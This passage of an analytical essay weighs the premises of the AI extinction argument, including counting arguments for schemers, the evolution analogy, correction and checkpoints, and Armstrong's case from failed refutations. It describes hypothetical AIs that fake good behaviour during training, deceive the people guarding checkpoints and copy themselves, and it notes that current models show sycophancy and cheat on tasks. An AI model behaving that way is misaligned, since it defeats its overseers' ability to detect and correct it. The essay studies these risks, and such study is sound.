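The thesis may also not apply to every kind of agent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes systems that always choose whatever best serves a fixed goal from systems that merely push towards a goal in familiar circumstances. An AI of the second kind might plan a supermarket's strategy and forecast its sales without ever considering taking over the world to increase profits. Grace also notes that seizing power only makes sense for an agent with long-term goals. For example, someone who only wants to win their current timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better training.

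Defenders reply that companies want AIs that can pursue difficult objectives by themselves, and Grace agrees that this is an incentive to build more single-minded systems. But she also sees an incentive against building them, because a system that pursues an objective regardless of the consequences is bad for its owner if the objective is slightly wrong.

These objections don't refute the premise, because an AI might be single-minded and care nothing for people. But they do undercut the inference from "power is useful for most goals" to "most powerful AIs would destroy humanity". Anyone defending that conclusion must argue for Svarc's stronger claim, and listing more uses for power is not enough.

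### The counting argument

In the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might pursue something its developers never trained it to pursue, because "there are many ways to perform well in training." Suppose a company trains an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving looks from the owner, or some mixture of these. Any of these would result in a red barn, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much smarter AI with other options. They conclude that the AI will probably have a wrong goal, since most of the possible goals are not the one the company wanted.

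Carlsmith has applied the same reasoning to schemers, AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims so that they can gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well is a good way to get through training whatever that goal is, while an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. On this reasoning, there are "more" possible schemers than honest AIs, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

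The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope answer with a parody. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The network saw only 992 problems in training. A function that gets all of those right can still give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other pairs, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

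19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

One of them picked at random would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, and the share that would get more than half right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Such networks actually learn to add numbers they have never seen, whereas the counting argument therefore implies that the network will memorise its 992 problems and fail at everything else.

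Bad networks do exist. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that scored almost perfectly on their training examples but below 53% on new ones, where random guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that scored 98.5% on new examples.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give every possibility the same probability when they have no reason to favour any of them. But the answer then depends on how they divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle from inside.

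- If someone picks the two ends of the line at random, the chance is 1/3.
- If they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, the chance is 1/2.
- If they pick the midpoint of the line at random from the whole area of the circle, the chance is 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the line. Similarly, the claim that most goals are bad doesn't give the probability of a bad goal until someone specifies how training selects among them.

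Gyges thinks a counting argument is central to the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares, who write that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Gyges compares this with creationists' calculations of the odds against a working protein forming by chance. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than picking them at random, and the human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar. AI developers likewise start from earlier models and enormous amounts of human writing.

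The best reply is that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. In the comments on their post, Steven Byrnes argues that a count should give more weight to simple possibilities, because a simple rule leaves more of the network's settings free to vary. Far more combinations of settings therefore produce addition than produce any particular table of random answers. Counting this way correctly predicts that networks will generalise. But Byrnes thinks it still predicts bad goals, because helpfulness is only one of very many possible goals. And if an AI understands that it is in training, it can give the right answers whatever its goal is, so the training data can't distinguish good goals from bad ones.

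Another commenter was not convinced and cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a simple video game. They trained an AI to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than look for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, although the counting argument suggests that a few extra examples would not help much, since countless strange goals would fit those too. Byrnes replied that an AI like this is nowhere near capable of scheming. He also conceded that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

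Grace argues that an AI's values don't have to match ours perfectly, because people's values already differ without catastrophe. The question is whether training gets close enough. Some defenders of the case for AI risk say human values are fragile, since leaving out a single one, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace responds that a face without a nose looks dreadful too, but image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. If AIs learn human values as well as they have learned human faces, the result could be good. She makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, because its real goals could be almost anything.

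Byrnes and Grace therefore more or less agree that the crux is whether training gives AIs good goals before they become able to fake good behaviour. If it does, more and better training data should help. If not, the counting argument keeps much of its force.

Belrose and Pope have shown that the simplest form of the argument is invalid, since reasoning of the same form leads to a false conclusion about addition. This weakens an important support for the premise but doesn't refute the premise itself, because a bad method of estimating a probability can't show that the true probability is low. In the discussion below the post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the reasonable middle position that a count provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers actually train AIs.

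One of that post's critics, who defends counting arguments, gave an example with made-up numbers. The chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network is friendly might be so small that it takes thousands of zeros to write down. Training on human text might raise the chance to about 20%, and further training might raise it to perhaps 50%. Even in this defender's example, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the effects of training.

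### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example of a process that optimised for one thing and produced minds that want another. Evolution "trained" humans to pass on their genes, they argue, but most people don't try to have as many children as possible. When sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of offspring, people did not rush to donate.

An online poll offered people the chance to pay $1 to have one of their chromosomes put into a million children whom they would never know. A child inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, so this is genetically equivalent to having about 43,500 children. Only about 51% of the more than 1,500 respondents accepted, and about 30% did at a price of $10,000. The people who ran the poll advise readers not to take it too seriously. The argument is that if evolution couldn't make people want what it selected for,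 developers should not expect AIs to want what training rewards.

Barnett and colleagues object that evolution and AI training work on different things. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns during life, and the brain does most of its learning by itself. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, directly adjusts every parameter, each time in the direction that would have improved the network's output. Evolution is more like someone who designs a training program and then leaves it to train the network. It isn't surprising if such an indirect process produces unexpected motives, but that is little evidence about what a process with much finer control would produce.

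Barnett and colleagues think a person's upbringing is a better comparison. Children who grow up in a culture that considers lending money at interest immoral will reliably come to think so too. In that case, they write, "You do get what you train for." *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* proposes another comparison, in which the genome corresponds to the code people write, not to the finished AI.

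S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay line by line, doubts the example about lending, pointing out that people have extramarital sex despite growing up in cultures that condemn it. This is only a partial answer, because Barnett and colleagues' claim was about what people come to believe and care about, and many people who have extramarital sex still believe it is wrong. But it does show that teaching someone a value doesn't guarantee they will act on it, and the danger from a superintelligence would depend on how it acts.

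Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from evolution, but argue that the difference makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that evolution had to fit everything it learned into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which left no room for a complete guide to when lying is useful. For ancestors who needed to look like good friends, the simplest solution was genes that made them real friends. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce an AI that sounds friendly without caring about anyone, just as an AI can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

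This reply gives a specific reason why training might not produce kindness, but it changes the argument from saying that training would go wrong because it resembles evolution to saying that it will go wrong because it differs from evolution. These claims could both be true, since they concern different features of evolution. But the new argument depends on the idea that gradient descent has many more possible solutions, most of which we wouldn't like. That is close to the counting argument, so the comparison with evolution no longer provides independent support. The reply also only partly answers the main objection, because finer control creates more ways for faults to arise but also gives developers more ways to correct them.

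Other defenders treat evolution as one illustration of a general point. In the LessWrong discussion *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, one of them says that an AI trained with a certain reward will not necessarily have an explicit goal of maximising that reward, and that other examples would show this equally well. This is true, but it establishes only that goals can go wrong, and the premise requires them to go wrong badly and in most cases. Charlie Steiner replies more specifically in the same discussion that future systems may do a lot of meta-learning, in which training produces a system that then learns for itself. Evolution would then be the better comparison, because it too shaped a learner without directly controlling what it learned.

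A critic can also point to evolution-like processes that gave people roughly what they wanted. Dog breeders couldn't directly control any puppy's brain, but they selected for friendliness over many generations and got mostly friendly dogs. This shows that indirect selection doesn't always produce alien motives, though it doesn't show that breeding would still work on an animal much smarter than the breeder.

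The objection by Barnett and colleagues weakens the comparison with evolution but doesn't refute the premise. The more someone relied on that comparison as evidence, the more the objection should lower their confidence. A reader convinced mainly by the story about genes and sperm banks should become noticeably less confident, but one who used it only to illustrate a mismatch between training and goals has little to revise.

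### When a support fails

Critics often treat refuting one argument for the premise as refuting the premise itself. Belrose and Pope come close to this when they argue that almost every argument for expecting schemers relies on the principle of indifference, and conclude that the probability of AIs becoming schemers spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. An estimate that low requires evidence against scheming as well as the rejection of a bad argument for it. Some of the evidence they offer is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. But their figure depends on how strong that evidence is, and it covers only AIs that pretend. The barn-painting AI that wants approving looks could have a harmful goal without hiding anything.

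The opposite mistake is to stay just as confident after a supporting argument fails. For example, a defender of the premise may concede that the comparison with evolution fails but say it was only an illustration. If the comparison was evidence for the premise, losing it should lower the defender's confidence at least somewhat.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much refuting an argument should lower someone's credence in the premise. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4, a credence of 20%, then gives the counting argument a Bayes factor of 3 and the comparison with evolution a Bayes factor of 2. If the two arguments are independent, multiplying the odds by both factors gives 6 to 4, a credence of 60%. If Belrose and Pope then persuade them that the counting argument provides no evidence, its Bayes factor becomes 1 and the odds fall to 2 to 4, or about 33%. If Barnett and colleagues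 persuade them to drop the comparison with evolution too, their credence returns to 20%. To go lower, they would need a positive reason to expect good goals, such as evidence that training reliably teaches AIs to care about people.

The calculation also depends on whether the supports are independent. If the comparison with evolution works only because many different goals fit the same training, it repeats part of the counting argument. In that case, 60% was too high from the start, and one good objection could greatly weaken both supports.

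Either mistake can be caught by asking people, before the discussion, what their credence would be without the support in question. A critic who says zero is treating a missing reason as a disproof. If a defender gives the same number with and without each of the four supports, none of them is the real reason for the belief, and the discussion should move to the real reason.

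## Test the premise that people could not prevent or correct it

Even if training usually gives AIs goals that conflict with human interests, people might never build the dangerous system, or might notice the fault and repair it. The AI risk argument therefore also depends on the premise that people could neither prevent a misaligned superintelligence nor correct it in time. Someone who predicts that AI will destroy humanity has to rule out both prevention and correction. Yudkowsky and Soares only have to rule out correction, because their thesis is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence.

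### The claim that alignment must work on the first try

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before an AI is able to kill everyone and the time after. They argue that engineers can change the AI's goals while it is still too weak to stop them, but that once it can kill everyone, it would win any fight. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, yet the methods must "work after the gap, on the first try", as Yudkowsky and Soares write in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote.

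This premise allows for any number of experiments on weaker AIs, but nobody could learn from the one experiment whose failure would kill the experimenters. A bank has a milder version of this problem with a new guard. It can watch him on camera for a year and learn how he behaves when he would be caught, but not what he will do on his first night alone and unwatched with an open vault. But if the bank has misjudged him, it loses some money and hires someone else.

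The argument therefore depends on two claims: that a failure after the gap would be final, and that success before the gap is poor evidence of success after it. Critics seldom dispute the first claim. Swoboda and colleagues also think humanity would probably get only one chance if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk. The second claim is much more open to dispute. Needing to succeed at the first attempt also doesn't make failure certain. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, partly because Apollo 10 had already flown a landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the surface, so only the final descent was new.

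### Learning from intermediate stages

Barnett and colleagues question why anyone should expect such a sharp line between before and after. Manufacturers made cars and planes safer by releasing versions, watching what went wrong and adjusting the next one. They argue that the same process could work for a technology that ends up extremely powerful. If parents used genetic engineering to make each generation smarter, their descendants could eventually defeat all unenhanced humans, but people would have had many generations to notice problems.

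Barnett and colleagues use Microsoft as an example of an intermediate stage. Nobody could easily switch the company off, but it couldn't easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to go through a similar stage, in which the AIs can resist control in some situations but not in others. They add that correcting problems as they appear already works. OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and they credit this to the company releasing models, seeing problems and patching them, rather than to a grand solution to alignment.

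The Microsoft comparison shows that power comes in degrees. It is less convincing as evidence that people could correct an AI with that much power, because Microsoft consists of employees who can resign, testify in court or refuse an order, and who would die along with everyone else. Gradual growth also doesn't remove the first try. One AI will still be the first that could win, and gradual growth guarantees only that the previous one was slightly weaker. A slight difference in power might still make a large difference to behaviour. If the bank removes its cameras one at a time, the guard may still have a reason to be honest until the last one is gone.

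Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with a story about people who try to enslave unfriendly dragons. They argue that it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow up, because once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That answer is weak, because the story is only meant to show that slow growth might not help. But the story assumes what it needs to prove, because the dragons are unfriendly from the start and their owners learn nothing from raising them. If young dragons bit people and the owners could breed the biting out, slow growth would be very useful.

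### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute is about whether faults in weak systems resemble those in strong ones, and whether the stage between the two lasts long enough for people to fix the faults. A small calculation with made-up numbers shows why both matter.

Suppose an early AI has 1,000 faults that people can see while it is still weak, and each round of testing and repair removes half of those that remain. If a round takes six months and the intermediate stage lasts five years, there is time for ten rounds, which leave about one fault. If the stage lasts only a year, there is time for two rounds, which leave 250. Even a hundred rounds would not remove a fault that appears only when the AI is able to win, because testing would not reveal it before then.

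Barnett and colleagues in effect assume that nearly all the important faults will be visible early and that there will be many rounds of correction. The dragon story is about a fault that stays hidden, so evidence about the speed of AI progress should make little difference to someone who finds the story convincing. Speed matters most to people who expect the faults to show but are unsure whether anyone will have time to fix them.

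The growing controllability of chatbots is modest evidence against the premise. Someone who expects correction to keep working might have predicted it with 90% confidence, while someone who expects correction to fail only at the last step might have predicted it with 60% confidence, since they also expect patches to visible faults to work. The Bayes factor is then 60/90, or two thirds, which lowers a 50% credence in the premise to 40%. Better evidence would be a repair made on a weak model that still holds, without further work, in a much stronger one that has new opportunities to misbehave.

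### The checkpoints objection

Some critics think catastrophe would require so many visible steps that people would stop it at one of them. Swoboda and colleagues trace the idea to several authors. Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. In 2023 Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would want to keep them alive until the whole economy ran without human labour. The technology executive Eric Schmidt asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.

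Swoboda and colleagues combine these into one argument, with five points at which people could intervene:

- deciding whether to build a superintelligence
- keeping control of the resources it needs
- deciding whether to automate the whole economy
- refusing it access to weapons of mass destruction
- shutting it down if it becomes a threat

They don't find the last four very promising, because each would come after a superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They see more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence, but this requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate. New abilities have appeared in AI models unexpectedly, and tools for looking inside a model can produce explanations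 that are plausible but wrong.

Having several checkpoints provides less protection if they can all fail for the same reason. If each of five checkpoints had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous AI, only one in 32 would get past them all. But the objections to the later checkpoints are all based on the AI being better at planning and deception than the people guarding them. If it can fool the people at one checkpoint, it can probably fool those at the others, so its chance of getting past all five could be close to one in two.

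Swoboda and colleagues' assessment has a weakness too. They start from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes planning and persuasion far beyond human ability, and infer that it would probably get round every obstacle. But being much better at persuasion doesn't mean that it would get a particular general to hand over a particular weapon. Their reply is also much weaker for AIs at roughly human level, which might depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. The checkpoints would be a substantial obstacle for such systems, unless companies voluntarily gave up control because automation was profitable.

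The objection's conclusion, that people have the *ability* to prevent catastrophe, also refutes only the claim that prevention is physically impossible. By "could not," most defenders mean instead that people won't manage it in practice, and having an opportunity to intervene doesn't ensure that anyone takes it.

### Computing limits and the speed of progress

One reason to expect a long intermediate stage between harmless and unbeatable AI is that AI needs hardware. Training a stronger model takes chips, data centres and electricity, and people need months or years to build a data centre or a power station. Even an AI clever enough to design its own successor would have to wait for the hardware to train it.

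Better algorithms weaken the argument because they let developers get the same performance from less hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, four years of research reduce the requirement 64-fold without any new chips. Two of the co-authors, Besiroglu and Erdil, also helped write the objection about intermediate stages, which is consistent with this estimate because halving every eight months is fast but still gradual.

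New evidence arrived in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that tracking it is key to understanding AI progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, meaning a word or part of a word, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Then average the negative logarithms:

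loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) then measured the pace for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier pace and about one year at the later pace.

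Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A sceptic who had seen that record in 2025 could reasonably have suspected a technical plateau. The fall in perplexity since then is strong evidence against an imminent stall, because it is perhaps three times as probable if AI is not about to stall as if it is. A plateau somewhere between today's models and superintelligence is still possible.

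It is weaker evidence that the intermediate stage will be too short. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that it has little test data. Even if the bend is real, it may have a less alarming explanation. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the pace should drop again when the backlog runs out.

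Loss also isn't the same as ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that METR put the acceleration in loss at between four and ten times, but that measures of what models can do did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models may differ in how well they use longer answers. Given these doubts, a Bayes factor of about 1.1 in favour of the premise seems fair for the seven-fold figure.

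Measures of ability show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index have risen 90% faster since April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which AP (2026) covered in November 2026, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

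In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist reads Epoch AI's data as showing that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps from the same change in training methods. On this reading, the two doublings don't show that progress is now four times as fast and will soon be eight times as fast. A single doubling would cut a five-year intermediate stage to two and a half years. In the calculation with 1,000 visible faults, that leaves time for five rounds of repair instead of ten, and about 31 faults would remain instead of one. AI may speed up the repairs as well, so a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

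Anthropic's December reply to OpenAI affects the hardware argument more directly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and cautioned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In an example from the post reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress.

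Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AIs take on more research into algorithms, even if training runs barely grow, though he still regards computing as an important foundation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines something that might slow this process. Some improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in huge ones, so AIs with no new hardware would gain less from them than past progress suggests. Davidson concludes that this does count against an explosion driven by software alone, but probably only slightly.

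Hardware therefore still makes an overnight leap unlikely, but it is a poor reason to expect decades of warning. For someone who had relied on it, the December evidence deserves a factor of about 1.2. Multiplying all the factors for correction, including the two thirds for controllable chatbots, gives

2/3 × 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.06

This moves a credence of 50% to about 51%. The figures are rough judgements, and the last three overlap because better algorithms are one cause of faster progress, but other reasonable choices would not change the result much. Moving from 50% to 95% would require a combined factor of 19, and the evidence on speed supports a far smaller one.

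### Whether anyone could stop it

Even if AI development doesn't stall, people could stop it deliberately. Swoboda and colleagues are pessimistic about this because no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in a 2023 open letter. They see little reason to expect companies to behave better when more money is at stake.

By late 2026 that evidence was less decisive. Pachocki had proposed that companies adopt common limits, and that no company cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan replied that he was eager to work on shared measures and that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Neither post commits a company to stop, so a factor of perhaps 0.9 against the premise is about right.

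The fall in computing requirements makes AI development harder to stop. A government can find a giant data centre fairly easily, but it would struggle to find every site that could handle a much smaller training run. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computers. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only *most* of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more computing. The fall in requirements deserves a factor of around 1.3. Together with the companies' new interest in limits, it would raise a 50% credence that nobody will stop development to about 54%.

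### Unlimited forces and reassuring histories

Katja Grace has warned against a common error in judging this premise, which is to treat any force above zero as unlimited. For example, the pressures that push AIs towards single-minded goals presumably have finite strength, so it matters how strong they are and how long they have to act.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* comes close to this error. It argues that an AI only slightly but consistently better than people at making decisions would be enough to disempower them completely, and illustrates this with a team video game. Every additional 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning, so the best players, about 12,000 points above average, should win at odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. But a 12,000-point lead isn't slight. On the same scale, a 150-point lead gives odds of 3^0.1, or about 1.12 to 1, which is a 53% chance of winning.

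A small advantage can add up. A player with a 53% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent games would have about a 97% chance of winning more than half. But this assumes that the rules stay the same, the losing side learns nothing, and both sides start each game with equal resources. People who control the power stations wouldn't have to accept those conditions, because they could cut off the AI's electricity.

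Critics make the same mistake when they point out that AI needs electricity and conclude that it can't advance quickly. In both cases it helps to ask how large the effect is compared with whatever counteracts it. An AI's advantage has to be large enough to overcome the resources people own and the actions they could take against it, and a shortage of chips has to slow developers more than better algorithms speed them up.

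Optimists make a mistake if they assume that trial and error will always make technology safe because it has in the past. Planes did become safer this way, but after each crash there were still investigators to examine the wreckage and airlines to buy the improved model. The record shows that people are good at learning from failures they survive. It cannot include a failure that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who cites the record should therefore be able to say which earlier, survivable failure would reveal the fault they expect people to fix. Barnett and colleagues can do this for sycophancy and for cheating on tasks, which they regard as plausible future risks because existing models already do both. For an AI that behaves well until it can defeat humanity, they would need to name an earlier sign that people could see.

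## Weigh the fact that no refutation has succeeded

Critics have weakened several of the reasons behind the AI risk argument, such as the counting argument and the comparison with evolution, but they have not shown that any of its premises is false. Some defenders treat that failure as further reason to believe the argument. Stuart Armstrong argued for this in 2013, in *The failure of counter-arguments argument*.

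### Armstrong's argument and the replies

Armstrong imagined someone who had just been convinced by reading Karl Marx, a creationist or Yudkowsky. The reader may have missed a subtle flaw or been swept up in the writing. Scientists can test creationism, and history has tested Marx's ideas, but Armstrong thought neither kind of check was available for AI risk, so he suggested looking at how the argument had stood up to criticism. Expert opponents' failure to find a flaw means much more than one reader's failure, because the opponents know the subject and want the argument to fail.

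His example was a critique of MIRI's focus on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Yudkowsky and Armstrong both replied, mostly by repeating earlier points with a different emphasis. Armstrong wrote that after a few such exchanges, answering critics becomes "a kind of paint-by-numbers process". In his opinion, 30% of the argument's strength came from the argument itself and 70% from the failure of counter-arguments. He would have put the 70% higher if the most prominent AI researchers had already seriously tried to refute the argument.

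Armstrong also pointed out that if a successful criticism would have lowered a reader's credence, a failed one must raise it, though the rise may be tiny. A man who looks in one drawer of a large house and doesn't find his keys should think it slightly more likely that he left them at work.

Readers replied that the argument had also failed to convince most experts, which should count against it. Armstrong agreed but considered this a small worry, because he suspected that the experts weren't being rational about AI risk. He could name only one person, the economist Robin Hanson, who had seriously engaged with the arguments and still rejected them. If hardly any experts had studied the argument closely, their disbelief is weak evidence against it. But this also weakens Armstrong's own case, because the experts' failure to find a flaw is then equally weak support for the argument.

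Another reader pointed out that people rarely accept any counter-argument to something they strongly believe. If a believer would dismiss every criticism, good or bad, then dismissing the latest one is no evidence that it was bad. Armstrong suggested that it might help to show the criticisms and replies to people who don't yet accept the argument, and ask them which ones work. He needs a check like that, since replies may come easily either because the argument is sound or because it is so flexible that its defenders can always find something to say.

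Readers also doubted that a large number of failed criticisms means much. A computer could generate millions of incoherent attacks on creationism without making creationism any more probable, and if a hundred experts make the same mistake, the last ninety add very little. Armstrong answered that experts who all make the same bad objection are probably unable to find a better one. But they may instead have stopped at the first objection that occurred to them. Suppose there is a flaw and each of ten critics has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, if they search independently, but only 20% if they all try the same idea.

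### The Bayes factor of a missing refutation

To get the size of the effect, a reader has to compare how probable the lack of a refutation is in two situations:

Bayes factor = chance of no refutation if the conclusion is true ÷ chance of no refutation if the conclusion is false

Someone whose prior is 10% starts with odds of 1 to 9. If the conclusion is true, critics will probably not have refuted the argument, so the top number might be 0.95. It is below 1 because critics could refute a faulty argument for a true conclusion. If the conclusion is false and the argument is valid, at least one premise is false, and the bottom number depends on how likely critics are to have exposed it by now.

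If they would have done so 70% of the time, the chance of no refutation is 0.30:

0.95 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.2

The odds become 3.2 to 9, a credence of about 26%. If critics would have exposed the false premise only 20% of the time, the chance of no refutation is 0.80:

0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

The odds are then 1.2 to 9, and the credence rises only to about 12%.

| Chance that critics would have exposed a false premise | Bayes factor | Credence, starting from 10% |
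|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 70% | 3.2 | 26% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 51% |
| 99% | 95 | 91% |

The lack of a refutation could by itself justify raising an estimate from 10% to MIRI's figure of more than 90% only if critics would almost certainly have exposed any false premise.

Even 0.95 may be too high. People often argue badly for true conclusions, so critics might refute the argument even though its conclusion is true. If that would happen 40% of the time, the 0.95 drops to 0.60. The factor then drops from 3.2 to 2, and the credence rises to 18% instead of 26%.

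Armstrong's 70% doesn't settle the size of the effect either, because it is only a share of the total. Bayes factors multiply, so one natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. Suppose the lack of a refutation has a Bayes factor of 3.2 and supplies 70% of the total. The argument itself then has a factor of about 1.6, and together they raise a credence of 10% to about 37%. If the lack of a refutation has a factor of only 1.2, the same division raises the credence to only about 13%.

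### Whether critics would have found the flaw

Philosophers of science have studied a similar question, which is when scientists can conclude that a theory has no serious rival because nobody has found one. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, gives the formula

P(none exists, given that nobody has found one) = 1 ÷ [1 + (1 − s) × (1/p − 1)]

Here p is the probability, before anyone looks, that there is no rival, and s is the chance that scientists would have found a rival if there were one. With p at 0.2 and s at 0.9, the probability that there is no rival rises to about 71% after a search finds none, so a thorough search can make up for a low prior. The calculation is the same as for refutations, except that the top number is exactly 1, because nobody can find a rival that doesn't exist.

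Dellsén names four things that affect s: how hard the subject is to think about, how willing scientists are to consider alternatives, how many and how skilled those scientists are, and how long they have had to look. He doesn't combine these into a number and uses them only to judge which theories have had a more thorough search for alternatives.

The AI risk argument is hard to test. It concerns minds unlike any that people have met, and its premises are mostly forecasts about machines that nobody has built. Even if one of those forecasts is wrong, critics may have no way to show it yet. A decisive refutation is therefore improbable whichever side is right, so the lack of one has a Bayes factor close to 1 and is only weak evidence for the argument.

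A flaw also has to get through several stages before it counts as a refutation. Able critics have to study the argument, find the flaw and publish it, and other people have to recognise that they are right. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 60%, 90% and 50%, each given that the earlier ones have happened, then

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.22

None of these guesses is especially low, yet the result is close to the 20% case.

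The history of the debate suggests that finding and recognising a flaw can take a long time. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online discussion from 2020, Ben Garfinkel recalled that people in his community had felt, a few years earlier, that all existing criticisms of the classic arguments were weak. Then in 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published an objection to the idea of a fast takeoff, and it seems to have changed many people's minds. Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. If he is right, critics could already have made this objection when Armstrong wrote that they had constantly failed.

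Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, objected that people there had noticed many problems with the classic arguments. Garfinkel agreed, and said Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. In that case, the Bayes factor is small instead because too few people had recognised the flaws that critics found. 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports that he still supported expanding work on AI safety, but thought the arguments had received too little scrutiny given the money and careers that people had committed to them.

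A commenter in the same discussion recalled that Karnofsky, the critic Armstrong had used as his example, announced in 2016 that he now took AI risk more seriously. This favours Armstrong, because an able critic moved towards the argument after looking at it more closely.

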